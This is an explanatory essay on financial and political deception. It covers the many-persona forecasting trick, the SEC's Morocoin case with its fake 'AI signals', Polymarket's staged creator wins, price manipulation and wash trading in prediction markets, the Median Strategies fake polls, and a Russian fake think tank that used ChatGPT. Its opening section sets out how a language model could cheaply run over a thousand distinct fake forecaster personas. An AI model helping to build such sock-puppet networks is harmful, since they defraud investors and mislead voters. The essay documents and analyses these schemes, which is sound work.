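If 1,024 personas each make ten random predictions with even odds of being right, on average one of them will get all ten right. The chance that every persona makes at least one mistake is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one perfect record is about 63%. Near misses are much more common. Of the 1,024 ways ten predictions can turn out, one has all ten right, ten have nine right and 45 have eight right. About 56 personas should therefore get eight or more right, and any of them could pass as a good analyst.

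The operator can also guarantee one perfect record by having 1,024 personas each predict a different sequence of ten market rises and falls. Those are all the possible sequences, so one persona will be right all ten times whatever the market does.

The old version of this trick works by post. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week the swindler writes only to the 5,120 who got the right prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, ten people have received ten correct predictions, and the swindler offers to manage their money. The scheme takes 20,460 letters, and it works because the recipients don't see the letters sent to other people.

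On social media the wrong predictions are public too. A reader who found dozens of accounts making opposite predictions in the same words would soon recognize the scheme. A language model makes the accounts harder to connect, because it can give each persona its own reasoning, voice and history. One might be a retired nurse who follows drug trials, and another a shipping clerk who watches freight rates.

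At GPT-4's 2023 price, 10,240 posts of 100 words would cost about $82, and phone checks for 1,024 accounts on X about $102. Writing the posts by hand would cost about $4,500 at Musser's average of $0.44 for a troll-farm post, which would not have stopped anyone who expected to steal millions. Keeping 1,024 characters distinct for ten weeks was probably harder than paying for the posts, and a model makes that much easier.

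Often the operator would not need so many personas. If followers can't see deleted posts, one account is enough, because the operator can make 20 coin-flip predictions, get ten right on average, and delete the rest. The operator can also predict events that are very likely to happen. If N personas each make n predictions, and each prediction has a probability *p* of being right, the expected number of perfect records is N × p^n. At p = 0.9, about one persona in three gets all ten predictions right, which looks like skill to a reader who doesn't check the odds.

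How much a perfect record proves depends on how it reached the reader. Suppose one forecaster in 100 is skilled and right 80% of the time, while the others guess and are right half the time. Someone who picks a forecaster at random and finds ten correct calls out of ten should put the chance of skill at about 53%, up from 1%. But if an operator with 1,024 guessing personas chose which record to show, the perfect record is no evidence of skill, because the operator would have had one to show anyway.

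All this shows that a thousand machine-written forecasters would be cheap, but not that anyone has built them. A fraudster who can fake the results outright has little reason to wait ten weeks to get them by luck.

### The Morocoin investment clubs

On 22 December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs in a federal court in Colorado. The details of the case, *SEC v. Morocoin*, come from the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) and are allegations. They may go uncontested, because Washington state has dissolved three of the seven companies and Colorado lists the other four as delinquent.

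The clubs were WhatsApp groups that operated between January 2024 and January 2025. They recruited through social media adverts, some of which featured deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. Each club had a "professor", who commented on the economy and on stocks, and an "assistant", who dealt with members day to day. Both sent trade recommendations, which they said came from AI-generated "signals". Some members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals. The SEC thinks that people in on the scheme wrote at least some of these posts.

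The professors and assistants then told members to open accounts with Morocoin, Berge or Cirkor. These sites showed real-time crypto prices and gave each member a balance that rose and fell, but no trading took place on them. Members who distrusted other people's screenshots might try the signals with a little money, but this natural test was unlikely to expose the fraud because the results in their own accounts were fabricated too.

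The clubs also used official credentials. One professor said he trusted Morocoin because of its licences, and Cirkor's website claimed one from the SEC. According to the SEC, the platforms had no such licences. They were registered as money services businesses, but that doesn't show that a company is legitimate. One club, the AI Investment Education Foundation, had also filed an adviser's form with the SEC, so anyone who looked it up could have found a real filing. The SEC had sued the club a month earlier over false statements in that form.

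Investors put in most of the money later, when the clubs promoted "security token offerings", which they compared to a company's first sale of shares. The issuers were supposedly developing brain implants, satellite communications and humanoid robots, but none of them existed. One professor promised "100% explosive profits!" at no risk, and an assistant said that members could make at least 500% in a week. One investor bought tokens at $2, saw the price pass $16 and believed he had made about $133,300. Another wrongly thought that a $1 million stake, partly funded by a fictitious loan from Morocoin, had grown to about $28 million.

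When investors tried to withdraw money, the platforms told them to repay their loans first, with money from outside their accounts. The platforms also announced that the SEC was investigating them and would freeze all accounts for about three years, but said members could pay a fee to speed up a withdrawal. Some investors paid, but none got any money back.

The SEC has so far traced $7.4 million in crypto losses to 57 American investors and $6.6 million in losses of ordinary money to 26. The groups may overlap, so there are between 57 and 83 victims, with an average loss between about $169,000 and $246,000. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* reports that several members had warned others on social media, and that one had reported a $156,000 loss to local police.

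These sums would easily have justified paying staff to write every WhatsApp message by hand. A chatbot may have helped, but the SEC doesn't allege that one did.

### AI as a sales claim

The clubs used AI tools to make deepfake adverts, which drew people into the groups by using a real person's reputation, much as the Hirschhausen adverts did. They also claimed that AI generated their trading signals. The SEC alleges that the signals did not come from AI, and lists the claim that the software existed among the clubs' false statements. A professor cited an AI program that had supposedly valued one of the fictitious companies at $20 billion.

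The claim was useful because members couldn't check it. People already know that computers trade shares, and a machine's signal doesn't need the explanation that a human tipster would have to give, which might sound foolish. The Record's report repeated the sales pitch as fact when it described the chats as full of "AI-generated investment tips".

The SEC (2025) asked the court for injunctions and civil penalties against all seven companies, and for the three platforms to give up their gains. Its public warning, *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*, advises people never to rely solely on a group chat when they invest, and cautions them about chat leaders who promote an "AI trading node" or an algorithm that picks stocks. It adds that trading in an app may be fake even if the app is in a well-known app store.

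### Trading-bot profits on X

The same sales claim appears in posts about Polymarket on X. *The "AI Quant Bot" Mirage* (Жуланов) describes a cluster of verified accounts that post success stories about AI trading bots. In one story, a man from Thailand makes $869,000 with an automated strategy. In another, somebody uses Claude to build a bot and earns $209,777 in 29 days. The posts show pictures of futuristic trading screens and link to Telegram bots that offer to copy a successful trader's bets once the user deposits money.

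Some of the pictures are plainly false. One shows a portfolio with 11 million bitcoins, more than half of all bitcoins ever mined. Жуланов also points to garbled labels and meaningless formulas on the trading screens as signs that an image generator made them. If so, AI was both the tool for making the pictures and part of the sales pitch, which was not the case with the Morocoin signals.

The evidence for a coordinated network is weak. Жуланов sells a rival alert service for Polymarket traders, gives no count of the accounts and names no victims. An attempt to check one trader's wallet on the public blockchain failed because the lookup service was down. The argument for common control is that the accounts use similar wording and AI-looking profile pictures, post at the same times and link to the same few Telegram bots. Independent scammers copying a successful format could produce most of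 these similarities.

Anyone can get close to a 99% success rate over 3,100 trades by buying contracts on near-certain events at 99 cents each, so Жуланов is wrong to treat that rate as impossible. This strategy makes roughly nothing, because the rare loss wipes out the small gains.

Жуланов also describes a better-documented network, which the blockchain investigator ZachXBT exposed in March 2026. Its operators ran more than ten X accounts. They bought old accounts that already had followers, posted emotional stories about war and politics, reshared them between accounts, attached a scam and then changed the usernames. Buying an old account saves months of waiting but doesn't provide a forecasting record, because the old posts won't contain correct predictions about this year's markets.

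### The videos from Polymarket's creators

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Traders can read a contract's price as the probability of the event. In 2022, Polymarket settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for this kind of trading, and agreed to stop offering its crypto-based exchange to Americans. Americans can still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

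The Wall Street Journal investigated Polymarket's social media marketing in *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (Long, Ostroff and colleagues, June 2026). The company had paid dozens of mostly college-age creators to film themselves betting on copies of its website. Creators said the pay often came to $2,000 to $3,000 a month and that the company told them not to disclose it.

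The reporters examined ten creators whose videos a Polymarket contractor had picked for wider distribution. Between December 2025 and mid-May 2026, these creators posted 1,105 videos promoting Polymarket.

| What the videos showed | Number or amount |
|---|---|
| Videos in which a creator appeared to place a bet | 778 |
| Total of those bets, none of them real | $1.9 million |
| Videos that used false or outdated material to show a win | 118 |
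| Winnings shown in those 118 videos | almost $900,000 |
| What the same bets would have lost on the real site | more than $166,000 |

In one video, the creator George Makihara appeared to win $100,000 by betting that President Trump would say "McDonald's" in public in January. Trump did not say it that month, and the clip in the video was two months old. More than 50 accounts made that bet on the real site, and all of them lost. Makihara declined to comment.

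These findings are strong because Polymarket publishes its trades, so the reporters could calculate what each bet would have earned. They found that at least 69 of the supposed wins would have been losses. They also found more than a dozen differences between the real site and the copies. On one copy, the buttons read "YES" and "NIR", short for Northern Ireland, instead of "YES" and "NO". The evidence that Polymarket itself built the copies is less direct. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company had built one of them, at the misspelled address poiymarket.com, and a few videos briefly showed web addresses that pointed to test sites for Polymarket's engineers. The poiymarket.com site went offline after the reporters asked about it.

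The contractor chose the ten creators rather than sampling them at random, so the share of fake bets among Polymarket's other creators may be different.

Razeen Khan, a student who made videos for Polymarket until March, compared them to fast-food adverts, where the burger looks better than the one you get. "You're still going to buy the burger," he told the Journal. The comparison leaves out the risk of losing, since someone who buys a burger still gets one, while people who bet on "McDonald's" got nothing. Winnings on a market like this come from other traders, so winning can't be the normal result for everyone. Yet only ten of the videos with misleading outcomes showed a loss or had a result the reporters couldn't determine. Roughly a quarter of all the videos used the word "free", often in phrases such as "free money".

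### Many copies and one hit

Polymarket also paid people to repost the videos. The marketing firm Virality managed these "clippers", many of them teenagers in Asia, and paid them only if at least 60% of their audience was American. It wanted the posts to seem "personal and organic". One employee told clippers to remove "Polymarket", and even "poly", from their account names.

That makes the clippers' accounts sock puppets, meaning accounts that pose as independent people but are run by someone with a hidden interest. They spread other people's fake wins rather than making their own forecasts, on a principle close to the one behind the 1,024 personas. In April a creator's video got 151 views on TikTok. Clippers reposted it from many accounts, and most copies got few views, but eventually one went viral. The operator makes many attempts and the platform's recommendation system hides the failures,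 so viewers see only the copy that went viral and may assume it became popular on its own.

The clipping campaign collected more than 140 million views on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to figures the Journal took from the analytics firm Tubular. The total includes clips of professional streamers as well as the students' videos, and it is weak evidence of how many people opened an account or lost money. Polymarket lost ground to its main rival, Kalshi, during the campaign, though it might have lost more without the videos. By May, Kalshi had about twice Polymarket's trading volume.

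Nothing the Journal found required a language model. People acted in the videos, using copied websites for the fake trades and old news clips and altered articles for the results. If the ten creators each earned $2,000 to $3,000 a month for all five and a half months, their videos cost about $100 to $150 each. An AI avatar could do the acting for less, as the synthetic doctors show, but a company with Polymarket's budget didn't need one.

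### Polymarket's reply and the regulators

Polymarket told the Journal that it was "committed to maintaining accurate, fair, and transparent markets" and would audit its active promotional content. Some creators added "@polymarket partner" to their profiles after the reporters began asking questions. By then they had also begun making videos about the company's new American app, which the CFTC does regulate. The Journal found simulated trades in those videos too.

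Five days after the article, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff wrote to the CFTC's chairman (U.S. Senate, 2026). They noted that the 2022 settlement included a $1.4 million penalty and asked whether a prediction market can legally use fake trades or simulated websites in its promotions without clearly disclosing them.

Lawyers disagreed about whether regulators would act. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Polymarket allegedly faked trades. Chances are slim Trump admin investigates*, quotes the gaming lawyer Daniel Wallach, who doubted that the CFTC would, since it had lost about a quarter of its staff and grown close to the industry. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. also invests in Polymarket and advises Kalshi. Steven Lofchie, a securities lawyer, thought the FTC might have the easier case because it polices advertising.

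Wallach's prediction was soon out of date, at least about an investigation. Legal Sports Report's *Reports* cites CNBC and the New York Times as saying that the CFTC was examining the company. *New York City probes Kalshi and Polymarket over social harms* (White, 2026) reports that in August the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, sent Polymarket and three other platforms questions about how they advertise to young people. A Washington, D.C., resident has also brought a proposed class action over the staged wins, and Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users* reports that the case has moved to federal court.

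In October the New York Post reported that Polymarket had dismissed its marketing chief, Matthew Modabber, after an internal investigation. Prediction News' *Polymarket fires CMO Modabber after internal probe into staged marketing materials* (2026) says the investigation found that he had created a fake web page with staged profits and run unauthorised promotions, and that the CFTC's inquiry was still open. Polymarket has not confirmed the dismissal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Post Reports Polymarket Dismissed Marketing Chief* (2026).

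Even if accurate, the reports leave much unexplained. Creators told the Journal that they sent finished videos to Polymarket for review, and that the company asked them to reshoot any that were dull or looked obviously fake. One of the earliest videos with signs of a fake trade, from June 2025, shows someone in the company's New York office placing a $100,000 bet, which would have won, that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, would say "good afternoon" at a press conference.

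## Fake polls and fake trading volume in prediction markets

The staged videos did not change the prices on Polymarket's real site. Those prices also signal credibility, because journalists and campaigns quote them as forecasts. CNN uses Kalshi's odds in its election coverage. Breen reports in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* that Eric Swalwell boasted of leading "every predictive market" while running for governor of California.

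### How a price becomes a probability

A contract on Karen Bass winning the Los Angeles mayoral election pays $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses. If it costs 64 cents, someone who puts her chance at 70% expects to gain 6 cents by buying one, and someone who puts it at 55% expects to gain 9 cents by betting against her. Purchases push the price up and bets against her push it down until the money on the two sides balances. People therefore read the price as the traders' combined estimate of her chances, weighted by how much each will bet.

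Reading a contract's price as the probability that it wins is roughly right. *Makers and Takers*, a study of Kalshi's contracts, found their prices highly informative, but also found that cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply.

A distorted price is hard to recognise after an election, because each election happens only once and a single result can't show that the price was wrong. In August 2026 Kalshi's market gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but David Crowley won. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%", Fortune (2026) reports. That is fair, since about one in 20 such favourites should lose.

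Someone can manipulate a prediction market by trading to move the price, faking trading activity to make the price look better supported than it is, or feeding traders false information so that they move the price.

### What it costs to push a price

Economists usually reply that trading to move a price loses money. Suppose Bass has a 64% chance of winning and a supporter buys contracts until they cost 74 cents. Anyone who knows better can correct the price by betting against Bass, and can expect to gain 10 cents a contract at the supporter's expense. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, cite several earlier works that predict manipulation will be very short-lived for this reason.

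The size of the loss depends on how deep the market is. It is easy to calculate for Manifold, a site where an automated market maker, not another trader, sells the contracts. The market maker holds *y* yes-shares and *n* no-shares, and the price is n/(n + y). When a buyer spends *x* on yes-shares, the market maker adds *x* to both reserves and then hands over enough yes-shares to bring the product of the reserves back to y × n. The new price is

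p′ = (n + x)² / ((n + x)² + yn)

Take a market with 100 shares of each kind, where the price is 50% and the event's true chance is also 50%.

| Price after the push | Amount spent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 100 | 25 |
| 95% | 336 | 129 |

Doubling a small push to the price quadruples the loss, so small distortions are very cheap. With ten times the reserves, the spending and losses would also be ten times as large. Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with each other, so the sums differ there, but a price with few offers behind it is also cheap to move.

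The argument that manipulators lose money depends on better-informed traders watching the market, and thin markets may have none. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races. In 87% of them, people had bet less than $10,000 or very few traders held the contracts. On Polymarket, 1% of the wallets (accounts that hold a trader's crypto) made up 68% of the volume.

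The research and advocacy group warns that only ten markets had as many participants as a typical poll. That comparison is misleading, because a few informed traders could set a good price without being a representative sample. The stronger point is that nobody may notice a bad price in a market with 50 wallets.

The argument also assumes that the better-informed traders have time to act. Polymarket sells contracts on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, reports that researchers studied about 16,000 of these contracts over two months and found repeated bursts of bitcoin buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement. The manipulators were moving the price of bitcoin itself, which decides who wins the bet. The researchers estimate that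 this shifted about $1.28 million, or about $80 per contract, from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. They blame the design of the contracts, not prediction markets in general.

Finally, some manipulators accept losing money on the bet because they gain elsewhere. A candidate's backer, for example, might count the loss as advertising. When the CFTC tried to stop Kalshi from offering election contracts, it argued that traders could create a false impression that a candidate was likely to win, and so affect fundraising and turnout. An appeals court found too little concrete evidence in 2024, and the agency dropped the case the next year. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Breen that the risk is greatest early in a primary, when several candidates are competing to become one faction's main choice. He sees less evidence that odds sway voters in two-candidate races.

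### Experiments that moved prices on purpose

Politicians bet on themselves to improve their odds in the early 20th century, and researchers have examined apparent attempts at manipulation in Berlin's 1999 state election and the 2012 American presidential race. These cases show that people try to manipulate prices, but they reveal little about whether it works, because nobody knows where the price would otherwise have gone. Researchers can solve that problem by betting in randomly chosen markets and comparing them with markets where they placed no bet.

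In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer published an experiment with bets on randomly chosen racehorses. He cancelled the bets about 12 minutes after placing them, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. A later experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, used 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election, which is too few to measure lasting effects well.

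Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 markets on Manifold, which had about 10,000 active users. In each market they placed a bet that raised the price by five percentage points or lowered it by five, or did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Prices moved back towards their old level fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or more activity, or if another platform had a market on the same question.

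Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Someone who sees 55% may assume other people know something and raise their own estimate, even though the five extra points came from an arbitrary bet. Goldman's rumour example works the same way, because each trader who accepts the price makes it look better supported.

Manifold's users play for charity donations and a place on the leaderboard, so they may have been less eager to correct a price than people with money at stake. But Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, and the results were broadly similar. The size of the bets matters more. Bets that moved prices by five points left most of them looking plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger push would persuade fewer people. Small distortions cost the least to make and are probably the most likely to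 last.

### Wash trading on Polymarket

Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners at no real risk, makes a market look busier than it is. If busy markets are harder to manipulate, this makes the market seem more trustworthy than it is. US law prohibits wash trading. Polymarket ranked the markets on its home page by trading volume over the last 24 hours, so wash trading there could also draw attention to a contract.

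In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading in every Polymarket trade since November 2022. The study was led from Columbia University and first released in November 2025. The trades are recorded on a public blockchain that doesn't name the wallets' owners. Earlier methods searched for closed loops, where shares pass through several wallets and return to the first. Wash traders can avoid such loops by using complicated routes, and an outsider who accepts one of their offers breaks the loop by accident.

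The Columbia method starts by scoring each wallet on how often it closes its positions, meaning that it sells what it bought instead of waiting for the result. Closing positions often doesn't prove that trades are fake, because the same is true of honest market makers, who earn a living by constantly buying and selling. So the algorithm repeatedly recalculates each wallet's score as a weighted average of its starting score and the scores of the wallets it trades with, until the scores settle.

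In a simplified example, a wallet's score gives equal weight to its own starting score and the scores of the wallets it trades with. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both start at 1 and stay there. A market maker also starts at 1, but its customers hold their bets to the end and start at 0. If they trade only with the market maker, its score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3. The algorithm then classifies trades between wallets with high enough scores as likely wash trades.

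It flagged nearly 25% of all volume and about 176,000 wallets, or 14% of the 1.26 million that had ever traded. The flagged share of weekly volume reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Flagged volume made up 45% of the total in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in crypto markets.

Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, because there is no definitive proof of which trades were wash trades. Honest high-speed traders who mostly dealt with each other could look similar. The researchers did find supporting evidence in shared display names and direct money transfers between wallets, which pointed to clusters of up to tens of thousands of wallets trading almost entirely among themselves.

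The most likely motive for the fake trading was a reward from Polymarket. Crypto companies often give free tokens to their most active early users, and traders expected Polymarket to do the same. It charged no fees during the period studied and did not check who its traders were, so one person could run thousands of wallets at little cost. A script can run that many wallets without a language model.

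Wash trading at the going price doesn't move it, so the odds may have been as accurate as ever. But it misleads people who treat volume as a sign of how many others agree with the odds. Some of the wallets and volume that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted may also belong to wash traders, which would mean there were even fewer real traders than its figures imply.

### Median Strategies

Someone can feed traders false information without a large stake or thousands of wallets. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published fake polls of three American elections. They showed Hong leading Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin, Bass leading the city councillor Nithya Raman by nearly 12 in Los Angeles, and Governor Joe Lombardo ahead by five in Nevada. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* notes that Crowley won in Wisconsin by half a point.

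Accounts on X that collect polls shared the numbers. Bass posted the Los Angeles poll as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", and the California Post ran a story on it. After the poll was exposed as fake, her campaign defended itself by saying that several news outlets had reported it, according to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). Invented commentators also gain credibility when others repeat them.

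The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne left Median out of their polling databases. Median had not explained who ran it or how it found its respondents, and it didn't answer when they asked. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne admitted that a firm with plausible answers might have been included.

Noah Goldberg of the Los Angeles Times got Median to confess on 17 August, four days after the Los Angeles poll appeared. The Guardian then used domain registration and other web records to trace the site to Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. He said he had worked alone and wanted to see whether fake polls could spread, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*.

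Prakash also said that he had built the website with AI, which saved him from hiring a web designer or doing some days of work himself. He thought a fake spreads easily "if you just make it look a bit pretty". The polls were a few numbers that anyone could make up. Median had no history, since its site was little more than a week old when it closed, and the Bass campaign did much of the distribution for free.

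In a second case in October, Wedgewood Polls admitted to using fabricated data and called its work an "experimental project" on the weaknesses of polling, according to Greene (2026) in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*. Roth Smith (2026) reports in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* that its results had fed into the averages of Decision Desk HQ and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin. Unlike Median, Wedgewood had reached forecasters whose job is to weigh polls.

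### Whether the fake poll moved the odds

Many people suspected that Median was a scheme to profit from prediction markets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that two people with direct knowledge of Prakash's trades on Kalshi said he had not bet on the races he invented polls for. A Polymarket employee said he didn't seem to have an account there. The Kalshi evidence is stronger because Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously. All three sources were unnamed, but nothing has contradicted Prakash's denial.

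Kalshi went further and presented the episode as a success. Its spokesman, Jack Such, called election markets "a filter for misinformation" and said they "barely reacted at all". The Associated Press and David Dayen of The American Prospect collected price data that can be used to check this claim for the Bass contract.

| Exchange and source | Before the poll | Soon after | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
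| Kalshi (Peoples and colleagues) | about 63 cents | about 65 cents | not given |
| Kalshi (Dayen) | 64.3 cents | 65.9 cents | 67.2 cents |
| Polymarket (Dayen) | 61 cents the day before | not given | 70 cents on 17 August |

Such's description fits Kalshi fairly well, where the price rose by two or three cents, but it fits Polymarket badly. Six minutes after the tweet about the poll, roughly 20 Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts on Bass, in a market where a typical trade that week had been under $10. The price then climbed nine cents in about four days and peaked before the Los Angeles Times exposed the fake. Some of that rise may have had other causes, since a single race has no control group. Peoples and colleagues detected no market movement from the Wisconsin and Nevada polls, so Median doesn't explain why Kalshi had Hong at 95%.

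Such also argued that traders lose money if they act on bad information, but that is true only of those who still hold their contracts when the truth comes out. Anyone who bought at 61 cents and sold at 70 made about 15% on a fake poll, at the expense of whoever bought from them. Dayen compares this to a pump-and-dump, in which fraudsters talk up an obscure share and sell it to the people they have convinced. The comparison is apt, but his claim that a fake poll can have no other purpose is too strong. Germain, for example, planted his fake hot dog ranking because he wanted a story.

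Kalshi's other evidence was its own study of the Los Angeles primary in June. A trader put more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star, and the company says this moved the odds for only nine seconds. Michigan Public reports no outside check of that figure, but it is plausible because the market was one of the busiest of its kind. By the morning after the vote, people had traded $51 million in Kalshi's contracts on the next mayor, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor*. But Kalshi chose the example, and a race that drew national attention is a poor guide to thousands of markets with less than $10,000 in them.

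A quick recovery from one large trade doesn't show that the price was right either. In the days before the primary, prices on both exchanges favoured Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff, while the largest polls of likely voters had him third, which is where he finished. As the count went on, his chance of advancing fell from 82% to 23%, by Kalshi's figures. Enthusiastic supporters could have kept his price too high with many small bets over several weeks, which a test of one big trade would miss, but honest misjudgement would look the same.

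### Paid posts about a stolen election

Influencers on X then shared graphs of Pratt's falling odds, falsely claiming they showed that officials were cheating him. In fact, California counts many postal ballots late, and these tend to favour Democrats. Kalshi and Polymarket had paid for some of the posts, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026).

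Mila Joy, who has half a million followers, reshared a Polymarket graph and wrote that officials were "counting votes until SPENCER LOSES". In a post sponsored by Kalshi, David Freeman asked whether California was cheating. Both posts carried a "paid partnership" label in tiny type, so these influencers, unlike the creators who staged winning bets, disclosed that they were paid. Former employees said the companies had offered up to $500 a post.

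Neither company seems to have ordered the fraud claims. They paid for attention and, according to the former employees, checked little of what they got. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, says an influencer whose sponsor's odds turn out wrong is better off alleging fraud than admitting the mistake, because alleging fraud keeps the contract. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan adds that people often confuse a candidate's odds with their share of the vote. To them, a fall from 82% to 23% looks like votes disappearing.

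After reporters asked, Kalshi told influencers to remove several posts and banned its affiliates from questioning the integrity of elections. Polymarket stopped sponsoring some posts but did not ask for their deletion. Joy's post was still online with its label when Michigan Public updated its report on 8 June. The evidence covers a handful of posts about one election and doesn't show how many readers believed them.

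AI played a clearer part in the news that Polymarket shows its traders. The site publishes AI-generated timelines of events, and an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center found them full of errors, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026). Some entries misrepresented real reporting, and others cited news stories that don't exist. Such errors can mislead people who are about to bet, even if nobody intended them to.

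## A fake research institute and other covert persona networks

The International Burke Institute (IBI) took much more work to create than Median Strategies, a website with a few invented numbers that lasted little more than a week. IBI presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel, with hundreds of scholars, a library of academic articles and a ranking of nearly 200 countries. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned a group of accounts in Russia that had been promoting it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the institute seems to have been the core of a covert influence operation, which used ChatGPT for only a small part of its work.

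### A think tank made from other people's research

OpenAI checked 36 articles that IBI's website linked to its experts. Thirty-four were copies from elsewhere on the internet, some years old and some under the wrong name. Kate Hooper and two colleagues wrote an article on migration at the Migration Policy Institute, a real think tank. IBI credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used a photograph from one of her old conference pages. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that IBI later changed the name to Hooper's.

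Copying articles probably suited the operators better than generating them with a chatbot would have. The copied articles contained real research, so a specialist would have found little wrong with them, and they gave a new website a back catalogue. The web address was registered in February 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing on archived copies of the site from before October of that year.

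IBI's list of experts included Noam Chomsky, Francis Fukuyama and two scholars who had died before IBI existed. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports that Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned from a reporter that he was on the list. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list named at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of IBI. UNICEF, supposedly a partner, denied any link.

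Anyone who looked up Polčák would have found a real professor, just as Hirschhausen's qualifications are real. Readers would have to ask the person directly, and few will write to a professor in Brno. Polčák could have complained only if he had known, and a website with few readers is easy to miss.

IBI's main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which supposedly measured the "true sovereignty" of countries in seven areas, from the economy to "cognitive sovereignty". Šlerka gives the top four as the United States, China, Switzerland and Russia, which puts Russia above every member of the EU. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* wrongly lists the US among the countries that scored below Russia.

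A high American score may even have helped the operators. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), they used the index to argue that certain countries were losing their sovereignty to the US, NATO and the EU. There is no agreed way to score cognitive sovereignty or to weigh it against the economy, so whoever builds such an index can produce almost any ranking and still make it look like a measurement.

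### Which parts needed ChatGPT

OpenAI passed its findings to Meta, which found and removed 24 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram. Between them, the two companies described how the operators made most of the parts.

| Part of the operation | How the operators made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and replies promoting IBI on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
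| Posts for a German-language Telegram channel, Lahme Ente ("lame duck") | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Logos for a dozen Telegram channels | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Invented analysts and journalists on Instagram, with portraits and talking videos | AI, with no tool named | Meta |
| Articles under the experts' names | Copying, in 34 of the 36 checked | OpenAI |
| Country reports | Not OpenAI's models; at least one was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language | OpenAI |
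| Conference appearances | Apparently a few real people in Israel | OpenAI |

According to a line at the top of Brandt's article, the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index. But OpenAI found that its models had produced none of the website's articles or country reports. The operators may have used another company's model for some of them, but they didn't need one to copy articles or put famous names on a list.

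The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the author was Russian. This instruction applied only to the text they gave it. An article on the website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours.

Leaked documents set out a planned budget of about $80,000 for the first six months, according to the Ukrainian site iPress, which summarises an investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim. A further 3 million roubles a month (roughly $37,000) would pay for content, work with opinion leaders and accommodation. At Musser's estimate of one cent per machine-written draft, one month of that funding would buy 3.7 million drafts. The operators may not have spent what they planned, but the text was clearly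 not the main expense.

### The audience

About 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts, according to Meta. OpenAI found that typical posts got few views and that IBI's official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but they mostly posted about politics and only some mentioned IBI.

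OpenAI placed IBI at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Category Three covers campaigns that use several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

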